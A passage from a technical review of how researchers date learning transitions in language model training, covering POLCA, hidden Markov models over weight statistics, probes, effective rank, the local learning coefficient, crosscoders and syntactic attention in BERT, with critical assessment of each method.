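A control experiment with 50 random directions suggests that POLCA has not found the direction in which the model learned to carry. With random directions, the purest group was still 90.2 percent carries, though it contained a smaller share of all carries (66 percent). This is probably because a token's gradient already reflects the skills the token needs, so its slope along almost any direction helps to separate carries from other digits. The choice of directions mattered much more for timing, since only 3.1 percent of the groups from random directions had a late break.

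Kangaslahti and colleagues say it is still an open question which set of directions is best. A sharply curved direction could combine several concepts, and requiring the directions to be at right angles to each other may split one concept across two. The method also keeps each direction fixed for the whole run, though the weights that matter for a skill may change during training.

The timing needs particular care because the weights move the same distance along *b* for every token. A burst of movement along *b* can therefore bend the curves of thousands of tokens at the same step, whether or not they share a skill. Plotting the movement along each direction next to the projected losses would help. If the movement is steady and the slopes change suddenly, the case for a break in learning is much stronger.

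A break in a projected loss is also not an internal or behavioural onset as defined here. The model's output on those tokens may have improved gradually throughout, because contributions from other directions smoothed out the break. POLCA is probably most useful for suggesting skills that a researcher can then measure directly with a probe or a set of prompts.

The method would be difficult to apply to larger models. The curvature calculation takes a lot of compute, and the formula is reliable only if the slope measured at one checkpoint stays roughly the same until the next. Checkpoints in the arithmetic run were at most 20 steps apart, but most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is probably too far for the approximation.

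### A few states for a whole training run

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, look for periods of training instead of groups of tokens. At every checkpoint they compute 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, and rescale them so that all are comparable. They then fit a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each checkpoint is in one of a small number of latent states. (These are labels for stretches of training and have nothing to do with the hidden states inside a transformer.)

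The model has two parts:

*P*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) and *z*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ Normal(μ<sub>*s*<sub>*t*</sub></sub>, Σ<sub>*s*<sub>*t*</sub></sub>)

The first is the probability of each state given the state at the previous checkpoint. The second describes how the statistics *z*<sub>*t*</sub> scatter around an average μ, with a spread Σ, given the current state. An algorithm finds the values that make the statistics from all the runs most likely, then assigns a state to every checkpoint. A transition is a step at which the state changes. Hu and colleagues choose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, using the fifth of the runs that they held out from the fitting.

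Because all runs share the same states, the method can compare the routes different seeds take. Hu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 40 seeds to add numbers modulo 113, a standard grokking task. The fastest runs went straight from state 1 to state 3, where they generalised, while slower ones passed through state 2 or through states 5 and 2. The fast route coincided with a medium-sized drop in the overall size of the weights, and the slow routes began with a smaller or larger drop. The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how long it took to generalise.

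Hu and colleagues define a detour as an optional state associated with slower learning. When they added layer normalisation and used smaller batches, the network learned about 30 times faster and every run took the same route. The detours therefore came from the training setup, not the task.

Changes of state don't always coincide with breaks in learning. In the original addition runs, the network memorised its training examples while still in state 1, so one of the two best-known transitions in grokking produced no change of state. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, learning was smooth, but the hidden Markov model still divided it into several states, and the size of the weights grew at every transition. A hidden Markov model has to describe a gradual trend as a series of levels.

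### Fifty Pythia runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method to language models. They trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, which together with the original runs makes 50 runs. They used five states for every size. The table gives the average step of each transition, without two unusual runs of the largest model.

| Model size | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
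|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

The paper's text places the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which contradicts these numbers. In the four smaller models, the timing of the transitions varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3,500 steps. In the 410M model, the standard deviation for the first three transitions was over 20,000 steps.

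The later transitions occur at similar steps across seeds, but they may not mark real phases. In the 14M model, the last four states lasted about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps, as one would expect if the method had cut a steady drift into equal pieces. Every run follows the same learning-rate schedule, so the drift and the cuts would look similar for every seed. The first transition is more likely to be a real change. In most model sizes it falls between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when accuracy on several tasks and probe performance also improve rapidly.

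The method was more informative about runs that went wrong. Two of the ten 410M runs had spikes in the loss and a sharp fall in accuracy. Both had entered the third of the five states early, long before their scores fell, and later returned to an earlier state, which none of the other runs did. The number of checkpoints in each state predicted final accuracy almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.99), but with only ten runs, this fit mostly reflects the two failures. Predictions were also reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computing time.

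Nobody has yet linked these states to particular mechanisms, such as induction heads. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that comparing seeds may not help, because the timing of the early transitions may vary too little between them. If a transition and the appearance of a mechanism always happen near step 2,000, they will coincide whether or not they are related. They suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training to test for a link.

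### Counting words in a small Shakespeare model

A much simpler approach is to look at the text a model produces. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. They place a transition at epochs 230 to 250. Around that time, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

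Hong and Hong's main evidence is the index of dispersion. They split the generated text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. Events that occur independently at a constant rate have a dispersion of 1. The dispersion of correct words started near 1 and ended below it, while that of incorrect words moved in the opposite direction. They interpret this as a reorganisation in how the model builds words.

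A simpler explanation for the swap is that the model gets more words right. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so if words are independent and a share *p* of them is correct, the dispersion is 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for incorrect ones. When *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second does the reverse. The same swap would occur if *p* rose gradually. The other main statistic, which measures how far the counts are from a Poisson distribution, depends on *p* in a similar way, so the fact that these measures change together is weak evidence for a sudden event.

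Their default decoding method may also have sharpened the change. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable character, so a small shift in probabilities can change the output abruptly. They say the transition is invisible in the loss, but none of the paper's 15 figures plots the loss. The peak in incorrect words doesn't follow from the formula above and deserves a closer look. A better test would measure the probability the model assigns to whole words from held-out text, separately for each seed, and compare a fit that includes a break with a smooth curve.

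## Dating the change inside the model

The rules for marking a break work on any curve, but a curve from inside the model is harder to interpret than a test score such as accuracy on verb agreement, which measures a skill. Effective rank doesn't measure a skill, and even a probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe. Some internal measurements, such as the attention scores for syntax and for induction heads, track a mechanism that researchers already suspect. Linear probes, effective rank, the local learning coefficient and crosscoders don't require one, so they apply more widely, but each dates a different kind of change.

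### Linear probes

To find out when the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B begin to separate singular from plural subjects, He and colleagues trained a new probe at each of 32 checkpoints. Reusing one probe would be unreliable, because the directions that carry information rotate during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that most of the features they tracked in Pythia-160M had directions after step 1,000 that were nearly at right angles to their directions before it. A probe trained on the final checkpoint could therefore fail at step 512 even if the information was there.

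The drawback of new probes is that each one can learn the task by itself. A hidden state in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 entries, and the simplest agreement test has 320 prompts. With more entries than prompts, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on held-out prompts is informative. He et al. also kept all prompts with the same noun on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe could memorise that "keys" goes with the label "plural" and use that to classify held-out prompts about keys.

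Four controls test for other ways in which a probe can score well:

| Control | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Probe at step 0 | An untrained network already passes the information along |
| Probe on the prompt's tokens alone | The words give the answer away without any processing by the network |
| Probe on random numbers | The classifier or the data split is faulty |
| Probe with shuffled labels | Accuracy this high can arise when there is nothing to learn |

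On the agreement test, the probes on prompt tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance, so neither explains why the real probe was close to its ceiling by step 512. Probes with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 across the tasks, so an onset threshold of 0.55 would be too close to that level.

The control at step 0 matters most for dating, so He and colleagues set the threshold for their word-category probes relative to the probes' initial accuracy. A network with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can often unscramble it. Billa reports high probe accuracy on untrained networks for tasks with few possible answers, such as judging whether one number is less than, equal to or greater than another.

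Billa's probes also show why the baseline has to match how the probe is scored. Just before the models could compare two-digit numbers, the probes scored 94 to 97 percent. But these models write answers one character at a time, and the G of GREATER determines the rest of the word. If the score covers every character, as Billa's description suggests, a probe that guesses the first letter and completes the word would get about 91 percent. On parity, where the answer is ODD or EVEN, the same strategy would get about 86 percent, and the probes scored 87 to 94 percent. Much of the probes' accuracy on both tasks may therefore come from spelling out the word after its first letter.

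A good control can also change the estimated onset of a skill. In the word-category probes on Pythia-160M's readout, the median accuracy over 35 categories rose from 0.499 at the start of training to 0.874 at the end, and most categories had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. However, a control probe given only each token's frequency, length and similar metadata did well on some categories early on. The median for the readout rows exceeded this control only from step 512. Before that, a rise in accuracy could mean that the rows had begun to reflect how common a word is rather than what it means.

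Even with all these controls, a linear probe can first detect information after it has appeared in the hidden states, because they may initially encode it in a form that no linear boundary can separate.

### Effective rank

A probe needs labels, so it only finds what a researcher has thought to label. Effective rank needs none. It measures how many directions the hidden states use, whatever those directions stand for. A researcher collects the hidden states for a set of texts as the rows of a matrix and computes its singular values σ, which measure how strongly the states extend along each direction. The formula, known as RankMe, is

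*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = σ<sub>*i*</sub> / (σ<sub>1</sub> + σ<sub>2</sub> + …)

RankMe = exp( −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> )

With two equal singular values, both shares are 0.5, the sum is ln 2, and RankMe is 2. With values of 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and RankMe is exp(0.325), or about 1.38, so the weak second direction adds about 0.4 to the count.

Billa uses this version. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Singular values of 9 and 1 then become 81 and 1, and RankMe is only 1.07.

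One of the two versions can even rise while the other falls. Suppose the hidden states start with one strong direction, with a singular value of 10, and 20 weak ones, each with a singular value of 1, and end with five equally strong directions. RankMe falls from 13.9 to 5 if it is computed from the singular values, but rises from 2.6 to 5 if it is computed from their squares. A study that reports an expansion or a collapse therefore has to state which version it used.

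Li and colleagues computed RankMe for the last token of 15,000 web texts, at checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again:

- **Collapse.** While the learning rate is still rising, the hidden states quickly collapse onto a few dominant directions.
- **Expansion.** The effective rank then grows two- to threefold. In Pythia, the model's probabilities increasingly match those from simple counts of which word follows a given run of words in the training text. This match peaks late in the phase.
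- **Compression.** The spread concentrates again on the strongest directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, comes in this phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improves during both expansion and compression.

The same sequence appeared in both model families, at several sizes and in intermediate layers, although the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may go through further expansions and compressions later.

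The link between the phases and particular skills is less clear. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear classifier, provided some classes were much more common than others and the classifier had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, because word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. This kind of training could therefore produce the phases in any such model, and the gains on TriviaQA could merely coincide with them.

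Billa tried to make the measurement more specific by computing RankMe separately for each task, using only that task's prompts. The lowest value differed between tasks. For modular arithmetic it was about 2.0 in models from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, which fits earlier evidence that such networks represent the numbers on a circle. But RankMe collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on all eight tasks, and in three Pythia models it reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256 on every benchmark. A collapse this early will precede any skill the model learns later, whether or not the two are connected.

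The effective rank also depends on the layer and the number of prompts. When it reached its minimum, the final layers had collapsed far more than the first. If each prompt contributes one hidden state, the effective rank can't exceed the number of prompts, which ranged from 16 to 200 in Billa's Pythia tests. Comparisons over time are reliable only if the prompts and layer stay the same.

### The local learning coefficient

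The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the loss surface around a checkpoint's weights. If many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, the LLC is low and the solution is simple in that sense. More precisely, let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε<sup>λ</sup>

where *c* is a constant and λ is the LLC. (In some cases there is an extra logarithmic factor.)

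With one weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the loss is within ε of the minimum when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval is 2ε<sup>1/2</sup> wide, and the LLC is the exponent, ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε<sup>1/4</sup>, and the LLC is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0. The contributions add up for a loss such as *w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>⁴, which has an LLC of ¾. Multiplying *w*² by 100 narrows the interval but leaves the exponent at ½, so in theory the LLC doesn't measure how steep the surface is.

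Nobody can measure this volume directly for a real network, so researchers sample the surroundings of the checkpoint. Starting from its weights, a program takes many small training steps with added random noise, while an extra term pulls it back towards the start like a spring. The estimate is

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

The factor *n*β sets how strongly the sampler is biased toward weights with low loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 21.7 in its language-model experiments. At that value, if the sampled weights have a loss 0.5 nats higher than the checkpoint's, the estimate is about 10.9.

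The formula gives the right answer in the simple case of a loss of *aw*² with no spring. The sampler moves less far when *a* is larger, so it raises the average loss by 1/(2*n*β) whatever *a* is. Multiplying by *n*β gives ½.

The spring is necessary because the theory assumes a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Without the spring, the sampler could move to weights with a lower loss. But the spring also makes the estimate depend on steepness. With the strength that Hoogland and colleagues used for their two-layer model (100 in their formula), a direction with *a* = 2.3 would contribute about ¼ instead of ½, and flatter directions would contribute even less. A rising estimate can therefore mean that more directions affect the loss, or that the loss has become steeper along directions that already affected it.

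Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and used the curve to cut training into stages. They smoothed it lightly, computed its slope against the logarithm of the step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope came close to zero. A stage therefore runs from one plateau to the next. They then looked for changes in the model that fell within each stage:

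| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It learned common phrases and began to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed |
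| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | They found no clear change |

The match is encouraging because the boundaries came from the LLC alone and other training seeds gave similar divisions. The LLC fell during LM3, so by this measure the model was becoming simpler while its loss still improved. Hoogland and colleagues don't have a full explanation for the fall.

The boundaries are less useful for dating when particular mechanisms began. During LM2, some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token, and the heads that later made up the induction circuit began to work together before the circuit's defining attention patterns had formed. A plateau marks a pause in the overall measure, and several developments can start, stop or overlap without producing one. The researchers also chose which developments to look for after they had divided up the run. With five stages and many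 possible measurements, they were likely to find a development that matched most stages.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) reduce the first problem by estimating the local learning coefficient for individual parts of a two-layer model. They use these estimates to track how attention heads differentiate and specialise during training. An onset in the curve for one part at least points to that component.

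The LLC may not show clear stages in other settings. Billa estimated it for a transformer with 405,000 parameters and found an early peak near step 400 followed by a continuous decline, with no distinct event before the model learned a hard task. But Billa's sampler used a much smaller step size and a much stronger spring, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Anyone who uses an LLC curve for dating should vary the step size and spring strength and check that the stage boundaries don't move.

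### Crosscoders over checkpoints

Effective rank and the LLC each reduce a checkpoint to one number, while a crosscoder tracks thousands of features. These features are directions in the hidden states that often correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

It extends an older tool, the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each hidden state from the few that are active. Training one at every checkpoint would give dictionaries that don't line up, so feature 500 at step 1,000 could have nothing to do with feature 500 at step 2,000. Crosscoders were first a way to share features between layers, which is the use that Barez and colleagues describe. Applied to training, a crosscoder fits one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. For an input *x*, it rebuilds the hidden state at checkpoint *t* as

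*a*<sup>*t*</sup>(*x*) ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) *d*<sub>1</sub><sup>*t*</sup> + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) *d*<sub>2</sub><sup>*t*</sup> + … + *b*<sup>*t*</sup>

The activation *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is how strongly feature *i* responds to the input, and it is shared by all checkpoints. The direction *d*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*t*</sup> and the constant *b*<sup>*t*</sup> are specific to each checkpoint. Training penalises every active feature in proportion to the length of its direction, so that length shrinks to almost zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help. Plotting the length across checkpoints shows when the feature formed. If it is near zero at step 512, small at step 1,000 and large at step 2,000, the feature formed between steps 512 and 2,000.

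#### Features in Pythia from step 0

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features. They chose 32 of the 154 checkpoints by a fixed schedule, taking all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest of the run.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Some of these appeared abruptly and others gradually, so the results don't show a separate sudden break for every feature. Features that a language model scored as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features.

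The length of a feature's direction seems to be a reasonable measure of the feature's strength. Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a feature was active, and the probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the direction was longer. The average correlation between length and error was −0.87.

To test causation, the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to Pythia-160M's choice of verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the choice, and keeping only those features largely restored it. Random features were far less effective in both tests. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". On a task that required identifying who received an object, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features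 wasn't enough to restore it.

The birth dates are fairly robust. Two more Pythia seeds, a GPT-2 model, a different text collection and a version with only 16 checkpoints all gave similar results. But the checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so "around step 1,000" covers a wide interval.

A new feature can also represent a concept the model already had. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all responded to repeated text, each during a different period of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint used exactly one feature for this concept, but larger dictionaries split the concept into more successive features. The crosscoder thus recorded features appearing and disappearing when the model had probably just refined an existing one. This may partly explain why induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared mostly between steps 10,000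 and 100,000, even though Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form after an amount of text that Pythia has processed by step 2,400.

#### Features that affect verb agreement

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. They first plotted each model's accuracy on verb agreement and the similarity of its middle-layer activations across checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near 50 percent to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. They picked the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000).

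To see when a feature matters for the task, they estimated how much removing it would shift the model from the right verb towards the wrong one. They then expressed the effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total over all checkpoints in the crosscoder. For three Pythia features, the shares were:

| Feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
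| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The general trend was from features for particular words or word fragments to features for grammatical classes, and it continued after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, shared features gradually replaced language-specific ones, mostly among languages with the Latin script.

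Bayazit and colleagues checked these shares by removing the top ten features one at a time. On the Pythia tests with distracting nouns or irregular plurals, the shares had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with the measured effects. The relative length of a feature's direction did worse, with correlations from 0.32, for the earliest pair of checkpoints, to 0.94. Birth dates based on length alone may therefore mislead, since a feature can be present well before or after it matters for a given task. However, the shares don't show how large the effects are, because effects of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same shares as effects of 2 and 1.

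These features provide limited evidence about timing, mainly because Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints by eye around changes in accuracy and activations. Any feature that formed between a checkpoint before the jump in accuracy and one after it will seem to have formed with the jump. The gap after 4 billion tokens is a bigger problem because it skips 140 of Pythia's checkpoints, so a feature that matters only at 286 billion tokens could have formed at almost any point in the run. A fixed schedule like that of Ge and colleagues avoids the first problem but requires a larger crosscoder.

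The crosscoder was also least accurate on the final checkpoint. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the middle layer's output with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Some late features may therefore be missing from the dictionary.

#### Features in the readout's weights

He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the rows of the readout instead of to hidden states, so they needed only the saved weights and no text. In their main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24 percent of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they refitted the dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 percent. Both dictionaries describe the same training run, so when a feature appears to peak and decay depends on which checkpoints went into the fit. A claim that features decay early needs checkpoints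 from close to the start of training.

### Different instruments, different dates

These methods give different dates for the early reorganisation in Pythia. Billa's effective rank reaches its minimum between steps 32 and 256. Song and colleagues found that, in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the share of deep-layer states in the region where trained models end up jumps between steps 256 and 512. The readout changes most between steps 512 and 1,600, and most crosscoder features begin to form around step 1,000. The model sizes differ, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, a date for "the internal onset" is incomplete without the method used to measure it, and whether a model appears to change internally before its behaviour changes can depend on the method the researcher chose.

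| Instrument | What it needs | Cost | What its onset shows | What its onset doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled prompts, hidden states and the four controls | Low: one pass over the prompts and a small fit per checkpoint | A linear classifier can now extract a given piece of information | That the model uses the information, or that it was absent before |
| Effective rank | Hidden states for a fixed set of texts, without labels | About 1 second per checkpoint for a model with 405,000 parameters | The hidden states began to use more or fewer directions | What those directions represent |
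| Local learning coefficient | The weights, text like the training data and a carefully tuned sampler | About 11 seconds per checkpoint for the same small model; about 200 GPU hours for a whole run of the 3-million-parameter model | The loss surface around the weights began to change in complexity | Which skill changed, or which component unless the estimate is for that component alone |
| Crosscoder | Hidden states from several checkpoints, usually for hundreds of millions of tokens | About 6 GPU hours for two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, 12 for three | A feature became strong or, with a causal test, began to affect a task | When this happened between the chosen checkpoints, or whether the feature replaced an earlier version of itself |

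## Syntax in BERT: internal structure first, grammar second

An internal onset is only worth comparing with a behavioural one if the internal measurement is plausibly linked to the skill. Chen and colleagues tracked a measurement with an obvious link, how well BERT's attention heads connect grammatically related words, and compared it with the model's accuracy on BLiMP. They then changed the attention during training to see whether the accuracy would change with it.

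### Reading a parse off attention heads

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to its parent, the word it depends on. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests", while "bird" and "nests" both depend on "builds", as its subject and object. Some of BERT's heads specialise in one such relation. For example, one head mostly links verbs to their objects, and another mostly links adjectives to their nouns. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

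To measure it, they turn a head's attention weights into guesses. The guessed parent of word *i* is the word *j* that maximises

max(α<sub>*ij*</sub>, α<sub>*ji*</sub>)

where α<sub>*ij*</sub> is the head's attention from word *i* to word *j*. (If a word consists of several tokens, they add up the attention going to those tokens and average the attention coming from them.) With these invented weights for "nests", the guess is "builds", which is correct:

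| Other word | Attention from "nests" | Attention to "nests" | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| bird | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| builds | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ugly | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

No head is good at every relation, so Chen and colleagues chose the most accurate head for each one. The overall score is the share of all word–parent pairs that the chosen heads get right. If the best head for objects finds 80 of 100 parents and the best head for adjectives finds 150 of 200, the score for those 300 pairs is 0.77. This is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), or "parse score" for short. They computed it on 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents, treating an automatic parser's output as the correct answers.

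The parse score doesn't show that BERT computes a whole parse. Scoring "nests" requires knowing beforehand that the word is an object, because that determines which head to use. Even with this help, the 25 finished MultiBERTs runs score only about 0.38 to 0.46, so their heads miss more than half of the links. These limits matter less for dating a transition, since the same procedure applies at every checkpoint and a sudden rise in the score still needs an explanation.

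Researchers have since adapted the method to models that process text from left to right. For example, *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 models. It covers only relations that involve function words and looks for the best head for each BLiMP subcategory.

### Two breaks within one drop in the loss

Chen and colleagues trained BERT on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, using three seeds. They planned a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, because some runs later became numerically unstable.

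BLiMP needs a score for whole sentences, and BERT only predicts masked tokens. The researchers therefore masked each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the correct ones:

score(*x*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | all the other tokens)

BERT gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. For instance, it should score "These patients do respect themselves" above the same sentence with "himself".

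In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The parse score rose sharply at the start of this drop. This is the structure onset, which co-author Naomi Saphra dates to about step 20,000 in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an essay on the study. The parse score then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise in the second part of the drop, at the capabilities onset. The two onsets are therefore less than about 10,000 steps, or 1.3 billion tokens, apart.

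Both dates come from the same second-difference rule, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. But part of the delay between them could come from dips in accuracy. Most groups of BLiMP tasks improved clearly at the capabilities onset, while accuracy on some groups first fell at the structure onset. The rule picks the point where a curve turns upward most sharply, and if the curve dips and recovers, that point is the bottom of the dip. The dips also suggest that the new attention patterns at first disrupted something that had been working.

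Other abilities improved before the capabilities onset. BERT's predictions of a masked word in short fragments of text jumped at the structure onset, at every fragment length the researchers tried, and so did most GLUE scores. The finding that structure comes first is therefore specific to BLiMP's minimal pairs.

A delay for BLiMP in particular would make sense if the model has to learn both to bring information to the verb's position through attention, such as the fact that the subject is plural, and to use that information in the later layers and the readout. Chen and colleagues compare this to a BIG-Bench chess task, where larger models got steadily better at offering legal moves before any could find checkmate.

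### Complexity between the two onsets

Chen and colleagues also measured the intrinsic dimension of BERT's hidden states, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the states lie. Their method, TwoNN, uses the distances from each state to its nearest neighbour, *r*<sub>1</sub>, and its second nearest, *r*<sub>2</sub>. If the states are spread evenly in each small neighbourhood, then

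dimension ≈ 1 / average of ln(*r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub>)

An average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and an average of 0.1 gives 10. In a space with many dimensions, the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. Unlike effective rank, this measure isn't inflated by curvature, so states along a bent line have an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if the line bends through many directions.

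The researchers used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the final vectors for the special token that opens each input. The dimension mostly fell during training, but it rose between the structure onset and the capabilities onset. They interpret the rise as memorisation and the later fall as compression, following a theory that networks generalise by discarding irrelevant information. The timing fits, but the rise isn't direct evidence of memorisation, because the model could equally have been adding new grammatical distinctions.

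Two other complexity measures add little. The squared length of the gradient also rose sharply at the structure onset and peaked at the capabilities onset. But in plain gradient descent, the loss falls at each step by roughly the learning rate times this quantity, so a steep drop in the loss and a long gradient are largely the same observation. The overall size of the weights grew throughout training, and grew faster after the capabilities onset, when the other two measures were falling.

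### Rewarding and penalising syntactic attention

The order of the two breaks doesn't show that the first one caused the second. To test that, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

objective = prediction loss + λ × (sum of γ over all grammatically related pairs)

γ(*i*, *j*) = strongest attention from *i* to *j* in any head + strongest attention from *j* to *i* in any head

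A positive λ penalises attention between related words, and a negative λ rewards it. Each γ lies between 0 and 2. The penalised models used λ = 0.001, which may still add noticeably to the loss. If a sequence has 400 related pairs with an average γ of 1, and the code doesn't rescale the sum, the penalty is 0.4, compared with a prediction loss of around 2 nats.

The term changed attention as intended. With the reward, the parse score jumped earlier than usual, and BLiMP accuracy followed earlier too. BLiMP accuracy began to rise before the parse score had levelled off, so the structure apparently needs to reach only a certain strength for accuracy to improve. With the penalty, neither curve had a clear break.

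The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors for BLiMP. In the last row, the penalty applied only for the first 3,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100K steps | GLUE, 100K | BLiMP, 100K | Loss, 300K steps | GLUE, 300K | BLiMP, 300K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| Rewarded | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
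| Penalised | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| Penalised for 3K steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

(The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but its own batch size gives about 13 billion.)

Grammar scores followed syntactic attention rather than the general quality of the model. The rewarded models predicted text much worse than the penalised ones, with a loss of 2.39 against 2.02, and did worse on GLUE, yet they did better on BLiMP. This is good evidence that the penalty does not lower grammar scores simply by making the model worse at everything.

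A comparison at equal loss supports the same conclusion. After 300,000 steps, the penalised models had a loss of 1.76, almost the same as the ordinary models had after 100,000. Their GLUE scores were also nearly equal, at 0.73 and 0.74, but the penalised models scored 0.62 on BLiMP and the ordinary ones 0.74. That gap is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it is only a little over twice its standard error and comes from three seeds per group.

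### The alternative strategy

With the penalty, the loss had a separate break at around step 6,000, long before the usual drop. For a while, the penalised models predicted text better than either the ordinary or the rewarded ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalised models had learned another way to predict words, one that syntactic attention normally outcompetes. They call the early break the alternative strategy onset.

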